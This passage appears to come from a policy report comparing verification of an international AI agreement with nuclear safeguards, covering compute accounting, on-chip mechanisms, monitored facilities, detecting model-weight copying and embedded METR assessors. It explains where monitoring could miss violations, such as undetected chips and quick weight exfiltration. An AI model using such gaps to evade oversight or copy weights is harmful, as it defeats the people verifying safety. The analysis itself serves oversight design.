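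The sensors would allow something close to nuclear material accountancy. Inspectors would estimate how much work the chips had done, subtract the work the developer declared and investigate the difference. As with material unaccounted for (MUF), they could miss a violation smaller than the measurement error. The 30,000 chips that could go unnoticed in Dean and Larsen's scheme would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days.

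The verification layers that rely on people are less precise, but they don't depend on measuring computing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI does more of the engineering.

In one respect, the six layers look more robust than the safeguards at a large reprocessing plant, because an engineer can still report a violation if a chip's security is flawed. At the plant, inspectors who doubt a camera or a seal must rely on poor measurements instead. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both work best when the government lets inspectors talk to staff freely, so an uncooperative government could weaken both at once.

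### When the hardware could be ready

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related measures by how soon governments could use them. Some belong in more than one group, depending on the version.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection |
| Near term | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software |
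| Needs research and development | Counters that record a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

The third group contains most of what a treaty would need, because its measures would let an inspector recognise misuse. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip measures, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

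The inspectors' workload would keep growing in the meantime. Even if the computing needed for a given capability only halved each year, they would have to do about 45 times as many checks by late 2031. Ansari also points out that governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last.

Physical inspection is ready now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot by itself provide continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore move all the chips an agreement covers into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have ongoing access, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This is blunt and would be costly for the owners, but verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing.

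### Weights cannot wait for the next visit

The conversion time for finished weights is close to zero, because the model is already trained. Copying two terabytes of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, for example, takes about 27 minutes, so even hourly inspections would be too slow.

More frequent checks or larger samples would not reveal that a model's weights had been copied, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors who compared the weights with an earlier fingerprint would still find a match.

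Inspectors would instead have to watch for copying as it happened, by continuously monitoring who has access and how much data leaves the system. The closest nuclear equivalents are the radiation detectors at a reprocessing plant's openings.

A gap in monitoring the weights would also do more damage than a gap at a plutonium store, where inspectors can remeasure the cans. If the monitoring fails for an hour, inspectors cannot later rule out copying by measuring the original weights.

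Once a copy of the trained model leaves the original site, inspectors there can't get to it, so they have to be in place before the developer finishes training.

### Assessors who stay at the company

Some AI companies have begun to let outside assessors work inside them for longer periods. These arrangements grew out of periodic reviews, many by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report Anthropic wrote about its own models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week period. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

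In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope.

This level of staffing is comparable to continuous inspection at a reprocessing plant. Six people who each work 220 days a year provide 1,320 man-days, more than the 1,095 needed to keep one inspector on site around the clock. But inspectors at a reprocessing plant track the plutonium, while METR's published work has mainly assessed how dangerous the models are and whether a company's account of the risks is sound. Those assessments would not necessarily reveal that someone had copied a model's weights.

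The legal basis is also much weaker. Unlike governments with safeguards agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI admit their assessors voluntarily. No treaty would stop either company from ending the arrangement, and no international rule requires their competitors to admit assessors.

The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask METR to delay publication. In the early 2026 pilot, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. In November, METR published an assessment of how quickly AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

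Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the IAEA also keeps commercial secrets. But the IAEA works for its member governments, which can question it at board meetings. A government that wanted to know what a rival country's AI laboratory was doing would have to trust assessors the laboratory had invited.
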